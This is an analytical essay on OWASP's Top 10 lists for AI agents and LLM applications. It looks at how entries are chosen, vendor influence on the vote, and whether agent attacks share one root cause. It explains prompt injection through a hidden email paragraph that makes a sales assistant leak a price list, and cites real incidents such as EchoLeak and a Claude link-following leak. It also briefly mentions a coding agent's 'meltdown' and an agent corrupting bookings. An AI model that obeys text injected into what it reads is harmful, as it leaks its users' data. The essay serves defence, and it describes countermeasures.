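# Named threat lists for AI agents: do they help or fragment security thinking?

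## What is a threat list, and what is it for?

A threat list is a short, numbered set of named security risks that a group publishes to direct attention to them. The best-known publisher is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose volunteers write security guidance. Its original list, the Top Ten for web applications, dates from 2003. In December 2025, OWASP added a list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the Agentic Top 10). It offers this list as "a clear starting point" for people who build or defend such systems (OWASP, 2025). The entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are: Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and Rogue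 Agents.

A list of ten named threats is easy to remember, teach and put in a contract, but several of the names may describe the same problem.

### An assistant that reads email

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that can use tools, keep memory and take actions over several steps. For example, a company might give a saleswoman an agent that reads her email, searches the company's files and sends messages in her name.

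One morning the saleswoman asks the agent to deal with anything urgent from suppliers. Ordinary software around the model combines the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, and her request into one long text. The model outputs a call to the inbox tool. The software fetches the emails, adds them to the text, and runs the model again on the longer version. This time the model may output a file search, and the software adds those results too. The loop continues until the model produces a message to send or a report to her. Everything the model reads at once is its context window. By mid-morning it contains text written by the saleswoman, the developer, her colleagues, and anyone else who knew her address and emailed her.

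Suppose one of the emails contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to find the current price list and send it to an outside address before replying. The saleswoman doesn't see the paragraph, but the model reads it in the same stream of text as her request and may act on it. If it does, the attacker gets the price list without using a password or breaking into any system. This is called prompt injection, where an AI model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data.

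Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. Language models have no such separation, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give it less weight, or run detectors over it. David C thinks these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, and that quite possibly nobody will ever find a fix for prompt injection that works as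 well as parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

The resulting advice is to limit what the agent can do when the trick works. While a model is processing strangers' emails, it should not be able to call privileged company tools that those strangers could not call themselves. This is hard to apply to the sales assistant, which is useful largely because it combines the inbox, the files and the outgoing mail.

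### Five words for five things

Security writers use five words about a case like this one, and the words refer to different things.

| Term | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of error that can produce vulnerabilities in many systems | Mixing instructions and outside text with no enforced boundary between them |
| Vulnerability | A specific condition in a system that lets someone break its security policy | This assistant can search every file and write to any address while a stranger's email is in its context window |
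| Attack | A sequence of actions that exploits a vulnerability | Someone sends the hidden paragraph, and the assistant finds and mails out the price list |
| Threat | A party or event that could cause harm through the system | A competitor who wants the price list |
| Risk | The likelihood of the harm, taken together with its size | The chance of a leak this year, and the contracts it would cost |

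MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps separate public catalogues for some of these. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, CVE lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products, CWE lists types of weakness, and CAPEC lists common methods of attack. The line between a weakness and a vulnerability is not sharp. When asked how they differ, MITRE (2009) called it "a deep philosophical question" before giving a short answer. *Vulnerability*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more than a dozen definitions. One reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity", but most use the word "weakness".

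The word "threat" causes the most trouble. A TaoSecurity blog post, *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), complained that journalists kept writing "threat" when they meant a vulnerability, and reserved the word for a party with the capability and intention to exploit one. NIST defines a threat more broadly, as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system. The choice of definition matters for agents. If an assistant misreads a request and mails a price list to a customer, that is a threat only under NIST's definition, because nobody intended it. Such accidents are a sizeable part of the public record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 disclosed events involving agents and other autonomous systems, and 92 of them had no attacker.

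Top-ten lists often put different kinds of problem side by side. In OWASP's Agentic Top 10, Agent Goal Hijack is something an attacker does, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities describes where a flaw gets in, Cascading Failures describes how far the damage spreads, and Rogue Agents can cover an agent that goes wrong with no attacker involved. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, objects to flat lists for this reason. Its example is a list that includes both prompt injection, which is a source of trouble, and unauthorised access, which is a form the trouble takes. The paper criticises two sets of safety tests for agents, not OWASP's list, but the same objection applies to that list.

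MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* likewise classifies the ten entries in the older web list as "categories", a label for groupings that are "not technically weaknesses". The category Broken Access Control alone includes badly configured cookies, files with the wrong permissions, and the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

### What each kind of list promises

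A taxonomy is the strictest kind of threat list. It comes with a procedure for putting each case in exactly one class, so two people looking at the same flaw should classify it the same way. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) compares this to zoology, where two animals of the same species always get the same classification.

An enumeration only gives each item a stable name and number. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), the proposal that led to CVE, showed why even this was worth having. A flaw from 1991 let outsiders get into a file-sharing system by guessing an identifier. One security database listed it as "nfs-guess", a scanning tool listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about patches. Someone at MITRE had to read all three descriptions to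 establish that they concerned the same flaw. For the file-sharing system as a whole, one scanner had 13 probes, which pointed to six advisories, while one database returned 20 entries and another returned four, and nobody could say how many flaws there were.

Mann and Christey wanted a plain list that would link these sources "and nothing more". They pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787 and Mendeleev's periodic table came more than eighty years later. The computer scientist Gene Spafford (1999) agreed in a mailing-list thread on naming vulnerabilities. He thought an enumeration was about the best anyone could hope for without more research into what vulnerabilities are.

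A ranked awareness list gives readers a few things to worry about first, without guaranteeing unique classes or complete coverage. OWASP calls the web Top Ten "primarily an awareness document". *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026) reproduces the introduction to the 2025 edition, in which OWASP concedes that ten categories without "some level of overlap" are "basically impossible". It is a little unfair to fault an awareness list for failing as a taxonomy unless people are using it as one. Numbered codes encourage that use, because ASI03 looks like the label of a class.

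### The case for lists, and the worry

Publishers claim four main uses for threat lists. The first in most accounts is a shared vocabulary. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work on the Agentic Top 10, promised "a shared language" in their launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. For example, the manager who buys the sales assistant may know nothing about prompt injection, but she can ask the supplier what it has done about ASI01, and the supplier's engineers will know what she means.

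Lists also help organisations set priorities. MITRE's yearly Top 25 ranks types of weakness by how often they cause newly recorded vulnerabilities and how severe the results are, and MITRE suggests that managers use it to measure progress. OWASP's guidance to the 2021 edition of its web list describes the list as "entry level" for training and the "bare minimum" for code review and penetration testing (hiring people to attack a system to find its holes). Organisations have nonetheless treated the list as an industry standard since 2003. No tool can test for some of the entries, such as insecure design, and OWASP says that any claim to cover the whole list is "simply untrue".

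The opposing worry is that separate names produce separate fixes for one problem. After the price list is stolen, for example, one team at the company might file the incident under Agent Goal Hijack and buy a filter for incoming mail. Another might file it under Tool Misuse and write rules for the file search. A third might file it under Identity and Privilege Abuse and make the assistant's passwords expire sooner. Each team could then mark its entry as addressed, but the assistant could still read a stranger's email, open confidential files and write to any address within a single task, and no team would be responsible for changing that.

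People who rely on a threat list may also miss threats it doesn't name. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3% coverage, but gave direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5% of the threats. The 193 threats are also one group's list, so the coverage figure partly measures how much the two lists differ.

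Some people also worry about the number of lists. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes "a fragmented landscape of security guidance" in which each framework covers "only slices" of the subject. As a remedy, it proposes another framework, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The complaint about fragmentation may be right, although Cisco sells security products and its own framework is the only one with a "yes" on every line of the report's comparison table.

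### Four checks

The question of whether named threat lists help or fragment security thinking is too broad to test directly. It breaks down into four narrower questions, and evidence could answer each one either way.

One test of a threat list is whether its entries differ in mechanism, the chain of causes that leads to the harm. If the examples under two entries follow the same chain, the entries are two names for one failure. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 Agentic Top 10 codes to 451 records, about two per record, and 350 records received more than one. This overlap could mean that some entries duplicate each other, but it could also come from incidents that deserve two codes because they involve what MITRE calls a "composite", two distinct weaknesses that must both be present before anyone can exploit them.

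Counts per category mean little unless people classify the same case alike. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security, cannot tell whether people do, because their second reviewer could see the labels already given. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that has its own classification scheme, used two coders who worked independently. They chose the same main class for 79% of the attacks they could compare, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but it leaves out their disagreement about what counts as one attack. Only 164 of the 367 attacks that either coder identified appeared in both sets. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted 6,639 incidents and could not reach agreement on some of them.

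A separate entry is useful if it needs a separate fix. Several entries may share a root cause, which is a condition whose removal would prevent a whole group of failures. For example, if taking away the sales assistant's right to write to unknown addresses would weaken the attack under three entries, listing them separately just adds paperwork. Poisoned memory should have its own entry if it needs a control that does nothing for the others. The coders in *Agents of Chaos* agreed on where a safeguard acts in 41% of cases, much less often than they agreed on the type of attack.

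The most important check, and the hardest to run, is whether named flaws become less common. It requires counts over many years, relative to the number of systems in use. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry cannot supply such rates because it samples what people disclose rather than what they deploy. Even a clear decline would not show that lists caused it. David C says that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, and credits better defaults and better approaches after a decade of breaches. Lists may have sped up the adoption of those defaults, or developers may have adopted them because of the breaches alone.

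## Who writes the lists for AI agents, and how are entries chosen?

OWASP's AI lists come from its GenAI Security Project, a group of volunteers with corporate sponsors. Steve Wilson founded the LLM Top 10, the project's list for applications built on large language models, and John Sotiropoulos chaired the newer Agentic Top 10. Until 2026, a risk was included in these lists because enough practitioners thought it belonged. The LLM Top 10 of August 2026 was the first to base its ranking partly on recorded incidents, and the incident counts did not support the practitioners' choice for first place.

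| Document | Published | Leaders | Basis for the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, first edition | May 2023 (draft), October 2023 (version 1.1) | Steve Wilson | Practitioners' judgement |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | November 2024 | Steve Wilson | Practitioners' judgement |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | February 2025 | The project's Agentic Security Initiative | Expert judgement |
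| Agentic Top 10 | December 2025 | John Sotiropoulos (chair), Keren Katz | Contributors' input, public comments, an expert review board, example incidents |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 edition | August 2026 | Steve Wilson, Rock Lambros | A vote (three-quarters) and incident counts (one-quarter) |

### Two editions from judgement alone

OWASP released a draft of the LLM Top 10 in May 2023 and version 1.1 that October, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* Contributors had almost no incidents to count. Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs in 2026 that the risks were purely theoretical at the start. He said people had only a general sense of how the models worked and thought prompt injection was like SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He says that assumption proved false, and that the common view now is that prompt injection is unavoidable.

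The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. It dropped Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft as separate entries and added two others. System Prompt Leakage concerns the developer's standing instructions to the model, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concerns the databases an application fetches passages from for the model to read. IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*, a notice for an engineers' briefing on that edition, credits the project with more than 600 contributors in 18 countries. The method for choosing entries had not changed. The project's leaders say that every edition before 2026 rested on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners about what mattered most.

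There is a good case for voting in a new field, because practitioners know things that aren't public. A tester who has broken into ten clients' assistants, for example, knows about weaknesses that no public database contains, because her work is confidential. But Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, while incident data shows what has caused harm. A risk that gets a lot of attention at conferences will do well in a vote even if it does little damage.

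### From a threats document to the Agentic Top 10

The LLM list already had an entry called Excessive Agency, for applications that give a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues thought agents needed deeper treatment. Their group, the Agentic Security Initiative, published *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025, followed by a threat-modelling guide, advice for developers and a survey of security products for agents. When the Agentic Top 10 came out in December, the group also released a minor update of the threats document to match the new list.

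In its press release, OWASP (2025) described more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. Both could be right if many people only commented on the public draft. Their article names the people who checked the list, but it doesn't mention a vote or give a rule for choosing ten entries from the candidates, so readers can't tell why Cascading Failures got its own entry or which candidates it was chosen over.

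The checking fell to what they call a Distinguished Expert Review Board, with eleven named members:

- Apostol Vassilev of NIST
- Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre
- Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI
- Chris Hughes, a writer and adviser on cybersecurity
- Hyrum Anderson of Cisco
- Egor Pushkin of Oracle Cloud
- Peter Bryan and Dan Jones, who lead Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find flaws)
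- Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services
- Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents

So six of the eleven worked for companies that sell AI systems, security for them, or both. As evidence of the initiative's influence, the launch article also cites Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which refer to its threats document or build it into their products. Both companies had staff on the board, which weakens that evidence.

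Sotiropoulos and colleagues attached incidents to entries as evidence, and the article names a case for six of the ten. For Agent Goal Hijack, the case is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. For Rogue Agents, it is the "meltdown" of a coding agent at the company Replit. The other four entries (Identity and Privilege Abuse, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) have a one-sentence description and no case, although the article later says that none of the risks is theoretical.

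Examples like these show that something can happen, but not that it happens more often than something left off the list. An editor still has to decide which entry each example illustrates. For instance, the article puts an exploit of GitHub's connector for AI agents under supply chain vulnerabilities, while the 2026 LLM Top 10 describes what looks like the same exploit under Prompt Injection. In that description, someone plants text in an issue tracker, and a user's model reads it and copies out code repositories with the user's credentials. The passage appears in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company.

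OWASP kept collecting cases after the launch. According to the news site Claw Times, a round-up published on 14 April 2026 covered eight incidents from the first months of the year and mapped each to both lists. In one, attackers breached Mexican government agencies using Anthropic's Claude to automate their reconnaissance and write exploits. Claude was the attackers' tool rather than their target, so a list of risks to AI applications has no obvious place for this breach. Eight incidents are also far too few to rank ten categories.

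### What went into the 2026 ranking

*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wilson led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros. The release was untidy. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading by a Taiwanese blogger, found the new edition on OWASP's resources page on 5 August, while the list's main page still listed the 2025 edition as the latest. The main page had not changed a week later.

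In a new step, the project checked the vote against records of past incidents. It gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, or about 14%, didn't contain enough detail to sort.

The vote then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders say they kept the incident share small because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They say a quarter is enough to move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

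All ten categories stayed on the list, one under a new name, and eight changed rank. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, and Unbounded Consumption (running up a victim's computing bill or exhausting the service) rose from tenth to sixth. Improper Output Handling, where a program uses a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to last. Patel says it fell because the entries above it became more urgent, not because it became safe.

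Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports where the vote and the incidents agreed and where they didn't:

- **Prompt Injection** came first in the vote. On incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten.
- **Misinformation**, where people or programs act on a model's false output, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents.
- **Sensitive Information Disclosure** was the one entry on which the two fully agreed, although Invicti also says that they agreed "most clearly" on Excessive Agency.

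Prompt injection fell outside the top ten in the ranking by incidents, so the project must have sorted incidents into at least eleven categories. The published list therefore also reflects a choice of which categories to keep.

Some practitioners dispute the result. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts Excessive Agency deserves its rank, because an AI system needs freedom to act to find and repair its own faults. This objection applies to the usual remedy, not to how often agents with too much access cause harm, which the incident count was meant to measure.

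### A formula that doesn't give the published list

Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the formula behind the split, and the most obvious one does not produce the published order. Suppose the project averaged places:

score = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place in the incidents

The entry with the lowest score ranks first. In the table, prompt injection's twelfth place on incidents is an assumption, and three other entries have places that fit Invicti's descriptions. Only prompt injection's place in the vote is on record.

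| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Score | Published place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.00 | 7 |

On these numbers prompt injection would finish third at best. It was not in the top ten for incidents, and even eleventh place there would only lower its score to 3.50. To beat an entry that is second on both measures, it would have needed fourth place or better on incidents.

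The project may have averaged scores instead of places, which would preserve the size of each lead. Suppose prompt injection scored 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 on incidents, while information disclosure scored 0.7 and 0.8. The weighted totals would be 0.775 and 0.725, so prompt injection would stay first. It stays first whenever its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. A lead that large is quite possible for a risk that voters have ranked first three times in a row.

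The other possibility is that the project made an exception. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders say the balance between votes and incidents determines every final rank. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect", meaning that its incident count is low because people put effort into defending against it. If the formula alone put prompt injection first, this effect explains the low count but did not affect the ranking. Otherwise, first place rests on a judgement made outside the 75/25 split. The vote totals and incident counts for each category would show which explanation is correct.

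### Well defended or overrated?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's argument: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could well be true, in which case the small number of recorded exploits would not be a reason to weaken defenses against injection.

But the argument would fit any risk that experts fear and databases rarely record, including one that experts fear too much. Distinguishing a well-defended risk from an overrated one requires data that incident databases don't hold. Logs of blocked attempts would help, since a well-defended risk should show many attempts and few successes, while an overrated one should show few attempts. Comparing companies would also help. If defence keeps the count down, companies that have spent little on it should suffer more injections per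 application than companies that have spent a lot. If both groups suffer equally few, the spending isn't protecting them. Paid testers could add a third measure by attacking live systems with and without the usual defences.

OWASP's argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its 2026 edition. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and the document advises readers to assume that the model will be fooled. If that is right, better detection can't be the main reason for the low count. The effective defence would have to be containment, which limits what a fooled model can reach. But Excessive Agency roughly means poor containment, and that entry ranked high in the incident record. The argument therefore holds only if companies are good at stopping injections but bad at limiting their agents. Some companies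 may fit that description, since buying a filter is easier than redesigning permissions, but nobody has shown that most do.

I think a simpler explanation deserves at least as much attention, which is that the records file prompt injection under other names.

 

Attacks usually start with prompt injection, but incident databases tend to record the outcome. For example, if a hidden paragraph in an email makes an AI sales assistant send out a confidential price list, the record may well list "confidential file disclosed" and omit the hidden paragraph. A classifier based only on that record would then count the case as Sensitive Information Disclosure rather than prompt injection.

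A diagram in the 2026 edition supports this reading. As Eric describes it, OWASP arranged the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways in, the middle ring holds amplifiers that turn a small failure into a large one, and the centre holds the final impacts. The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. They have dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. One attack can pass through all three rings, so the entry it is counted under depends on which stage the record describes.

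This explanation is easy to test. Someone could draw 400 incidents at random from those filed under other entries, read the original reports, and count how many incidents began with injected text. A sample of that size would give the share to within about five percentage points. The 1,075 discarded records are worth checking too, because an injection is easy to miss in a report with little detail.

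The choice of databases may also have raised the count for misinformation. A false answer from a public chatbot is visible to anyone and makes a good news story, while an injection against a company's internal assistant may never become public. Invicti takes the high count as a warning that practitioners underrate the risk, now that a model's wrong answer can trigger a tool call or end up in working code. Invicti may be right, but the count can't show that without a rough estimate of how many cases of each kind go unreported.

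### Voters with something to sell

Who votes matters because the vote carries three-quarters of the weight. Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers of his column on the 2026 list to keep both roles in mind. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors along with the new edition in September: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. The announcement included statements of support from five companies, all of which sell security products. One came from Bargury of Zenity, who had sat on the review board for the Agentic Top 10. He said that enterprises should start with Excessive Agency and contain what a fooled agent can reach, which is close to what his company does.

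The same announcement promoted an expanded directory of AI security products. It gave the project's membership as more than 30,000, but this is the size of its LinkedIn group, and accounts of the vote mention only hundreds of practitioners. The announcement does not break down voters by employer.

None of this shows that anyone distorted the list. Many people who understand these attacks work at companies that sell AI or security, and a list written without Microsoft's red team would probably be worse. Wilson's own advice, as Constantin summarises it, is mostly about design, and a company could follow much of it without buying anything. It includes read-only tools, requests that run with the user's own limited permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

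The Excessive Agency entry suits the sponsors, but incident data also supports its rise, so readers can accept its rank without trusting the voters. Prompt injection's rank does depend on that trust, because the incidents suggest a lower rank and the argument for setting them aside relies on crediting the industry's defences. A table of votes by type of employer would show whether people who sell those defences rank prompt injection higher than other voters do. OWASP has a reason to publish one, since a vendor-backed entry on its web list caused a public dispute in 2017.

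### Titles, threats and fixes that don't match

Ranks are only useful if the entries are sound, and Rich Harang thought several entries in the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs were not. Harang works on LLM security and contributed to the first version of the list but not to the 2025 edition. He reviewed each entry in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* in January 2025. He considered the list a net good and praised the entries on prompt injection and output handling. His main complaint was that titles often didn't fit the threats under them, and that the mitigations often didn't fit either the titles or the threats.

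The Sensitive Information Disclosure entry, for example, recommended homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. This protects a customer's data from whoever runs the model. But the entry was about people who type in prompts and read confidential data in the answers, and the encryption doesn't stop them. A team could spend a lot of money following the advice and be no safer from that threat.

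Data and Model Poisoning had the opposite fault because it left out a fix. It recommended tracking versions but not restricting who can change the training data, which Harang thought was the most important measure, since there is little point in cleaning data that someone can contaminate again. He also found the entry hard to distinguish from Supply Chain, and noticed that one of its scenarios was really prompt injection.

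Harang objected to the name "System Prompt Leakage". He argued that developers should treat the system prompt as public, so the danger is relying on its secrecy rather than the leak itself. The entry listed keeping security controls outside the model only as its fourth mitigation, and Harang would have put it first.

The 2026 edition changed some of the entries he criticised:

| Entry in 2025 | Harang's objection | The entry in 2026 |
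|---|---|---|
| System Prompt Leakage | The name points at the leak instead of the misplaced trust | Now Hidden Context Exposure; tells developers to assume that others will discover the hidden text |
| Unbounded Consumption | Mixes running up costs with copying the model, and offers fixes for the copying | Centres on cost, with spending caps and automatic cut-offs; still includes copying the model |
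| Misinformation | Not strictly a security issue | Up two places; now stresses wrong answers that lead to wrong actions |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | OWASP could divide it among three other entries | Same scope, one place lower |
| Excessive Agency | Should be called "Failure to Implement Least Privilege" | Same name, three places higher |

The change to the System Prompt Leakage entry comes closest to what Harang asked for. Invicti quotes the new advice that nothing in the hidden context "should be considered a secret", and Eric adds that developers must not use that context as their only barrier to unauthorised access. But the new name still describes an exposure, so a reader who sees only the title could make the mistake Harang described. His post may have had nothing to do with the change. Agents put tool descriptions and retrieved documents into the context window alongside the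 system prompt, which was itself a reason to widen the entry.

OWASP responded differently to his objection to Misinformation. It kept the entry and gave a better reason for including it on a security list: a false statement can now trigger an action without anyone reading it first. That reason is strong for agents but weak for chatbots that only talk, and the incident count doesn't separate the two.

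Excessive Agency rose to third place, although the NTTデータ先端技術 column found no notable additions to its text. The column concluded that a long-expected problem had now shown up in practice. Harang had already approved of the entry's mitigations, which give each tool a narrow purpose and only the access it needs. He had also wanted a title that described what developers had failed to do, but the entry did not get one.

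## Are most attacks on AI agents one failure under several names?

Many attacks on AI agents share one failure, in which an agent reads text written by someone it has no reason to obey, then acts on it with permissions the writer lacks. Goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and data theft can all begin this way. Designs that restrict what outside text may influence have cut attack success to almost nothing on several benchmarks, whatever the attacker's goal, although agents built this way often finish fewer tasks. These designs don't protect against a malicious tool that the developer has chosen to trust, or a model that makes a damaging mistake with no attacker involved.

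### A compiler with two masters

The idea is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. The engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could save those statistics.

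The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who was not allowed to write to that file entered its name as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler, which was allowed to write there, overwrote the bills.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the permission attached to it, and had "no way to keep them apart". The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the extra permission.

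Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Customers would have no capability for the billing file, so they could not pass one to the compiler.

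### From the compiler to the agent

The case for a single root cause applies Hardy's story to agents, in five steps:

1. Everything a model reads arrives as one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks who wrote each part, or whether the writer may give orders.
3. Text from an outsider can therefore change which tool call the model outputs.
4. The software around the model runs that call with the agent's permissions, not the outsider's.
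5. So the outsider can do roughly what the agent can do, and the kind of harm depends on which tools the agent has.

On this view, many entries on a threat list describe differences at step five. The sales assistant, for example, read a hidden paragraph in an email and sent out the price list. The same paragraph could have poisoned the assistant's memory if it could also save notes for later sessions, made it run code if it had a command line, or spread to a second agent if it had one to delegate to.

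Three well-known accounts share most of these steps but put the cause in different places. David C, who made the earlier comparison with SQL injection, puts it at step two. He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" that, unlike Hardy's compiler, may never be fully repairable. Developers should therefore assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the risk that remains after other safeguards is unacceptable, he thinks the system may be a poor use for a language model.

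Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three features of agents in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three lets an attacker steal the data, and he thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of them. He also says SQL injection has "the same underlying problem" as prompt injection. David C agrees that both attacks mix trusted and untrusted text, but he considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete cure.

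| Account | Where the cause lies | What removing it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| David C | The model enforces no boundary between instructions and data | Orders hidden in outside text | False information that the model believes, and its own mistakes |
| Hardy, applied to agents | The agent can't tie each use of its authority to the person it is acting for | Outsiders borrowing the agent's permissions | Harm that the person in charge has the right to cause |
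| Willison | One agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way out | Theft of data | Damage that sends nothing out, such as deleted files |

The theft of the price list needed all of these conditions, so removing any one would have prevented it. Each condition is a root cause of a different group of failures. Excess authority contributes to the widest range of failures because it also matters when nobody is attacking. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that corrupts customers' bookings during a routine request by leaving a condition out of a database command. Giving the agent read-only access to the database would prevent this damage whether it was accidental or deliberate, but a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not prevent the accident.

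Willison's condition is the easiest to explain to a buyer, but it's hard to be sure that every route for data to leave has been closed. Van hamme and colleagues modelled a customer-support AI agent, with a malicious customer trying to extract other customers' records. Cutting the agent's command line off from the network left their risk rating at its maximum, because the agent could still send email and the chat program would still load images from web addresses containing stolen data. The rating fell to moderate only after they also restricted email recipients and cleaned up links in the agent's messages. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured attack rates.

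Real products have had the same problem. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the pattern of web links it followed, even though its web tool refused addresses the model had composed itself. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links inside the pages it fetched.

### Designs that ignore what the attacker wants

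If many named attacks share a cause, a single design should stop attacks listed under different names. The engineer wouldn't need to know whether the attacker wanted a file, a payment or lasting influence through the agent's memory.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the rule behind such designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build this in:

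| Pattern | How it works | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about its own document |
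| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Corrupt values that the planning model passes along unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence that query |

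CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the pattern of writing code first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out. A quarantined model with no tools handles any outside text the program needs to process. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and can refuse a tool call that breaks a policy.

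For the sales assistant, the program might fetch the suppliers' emails, have the quarantined model summarise each one, and show the summaries to the saleswoman. The hidden paragraph would reach only the quarantined model. It could spoil a summary, but it couldn't add a step that searches for the price list, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the email was fetched.

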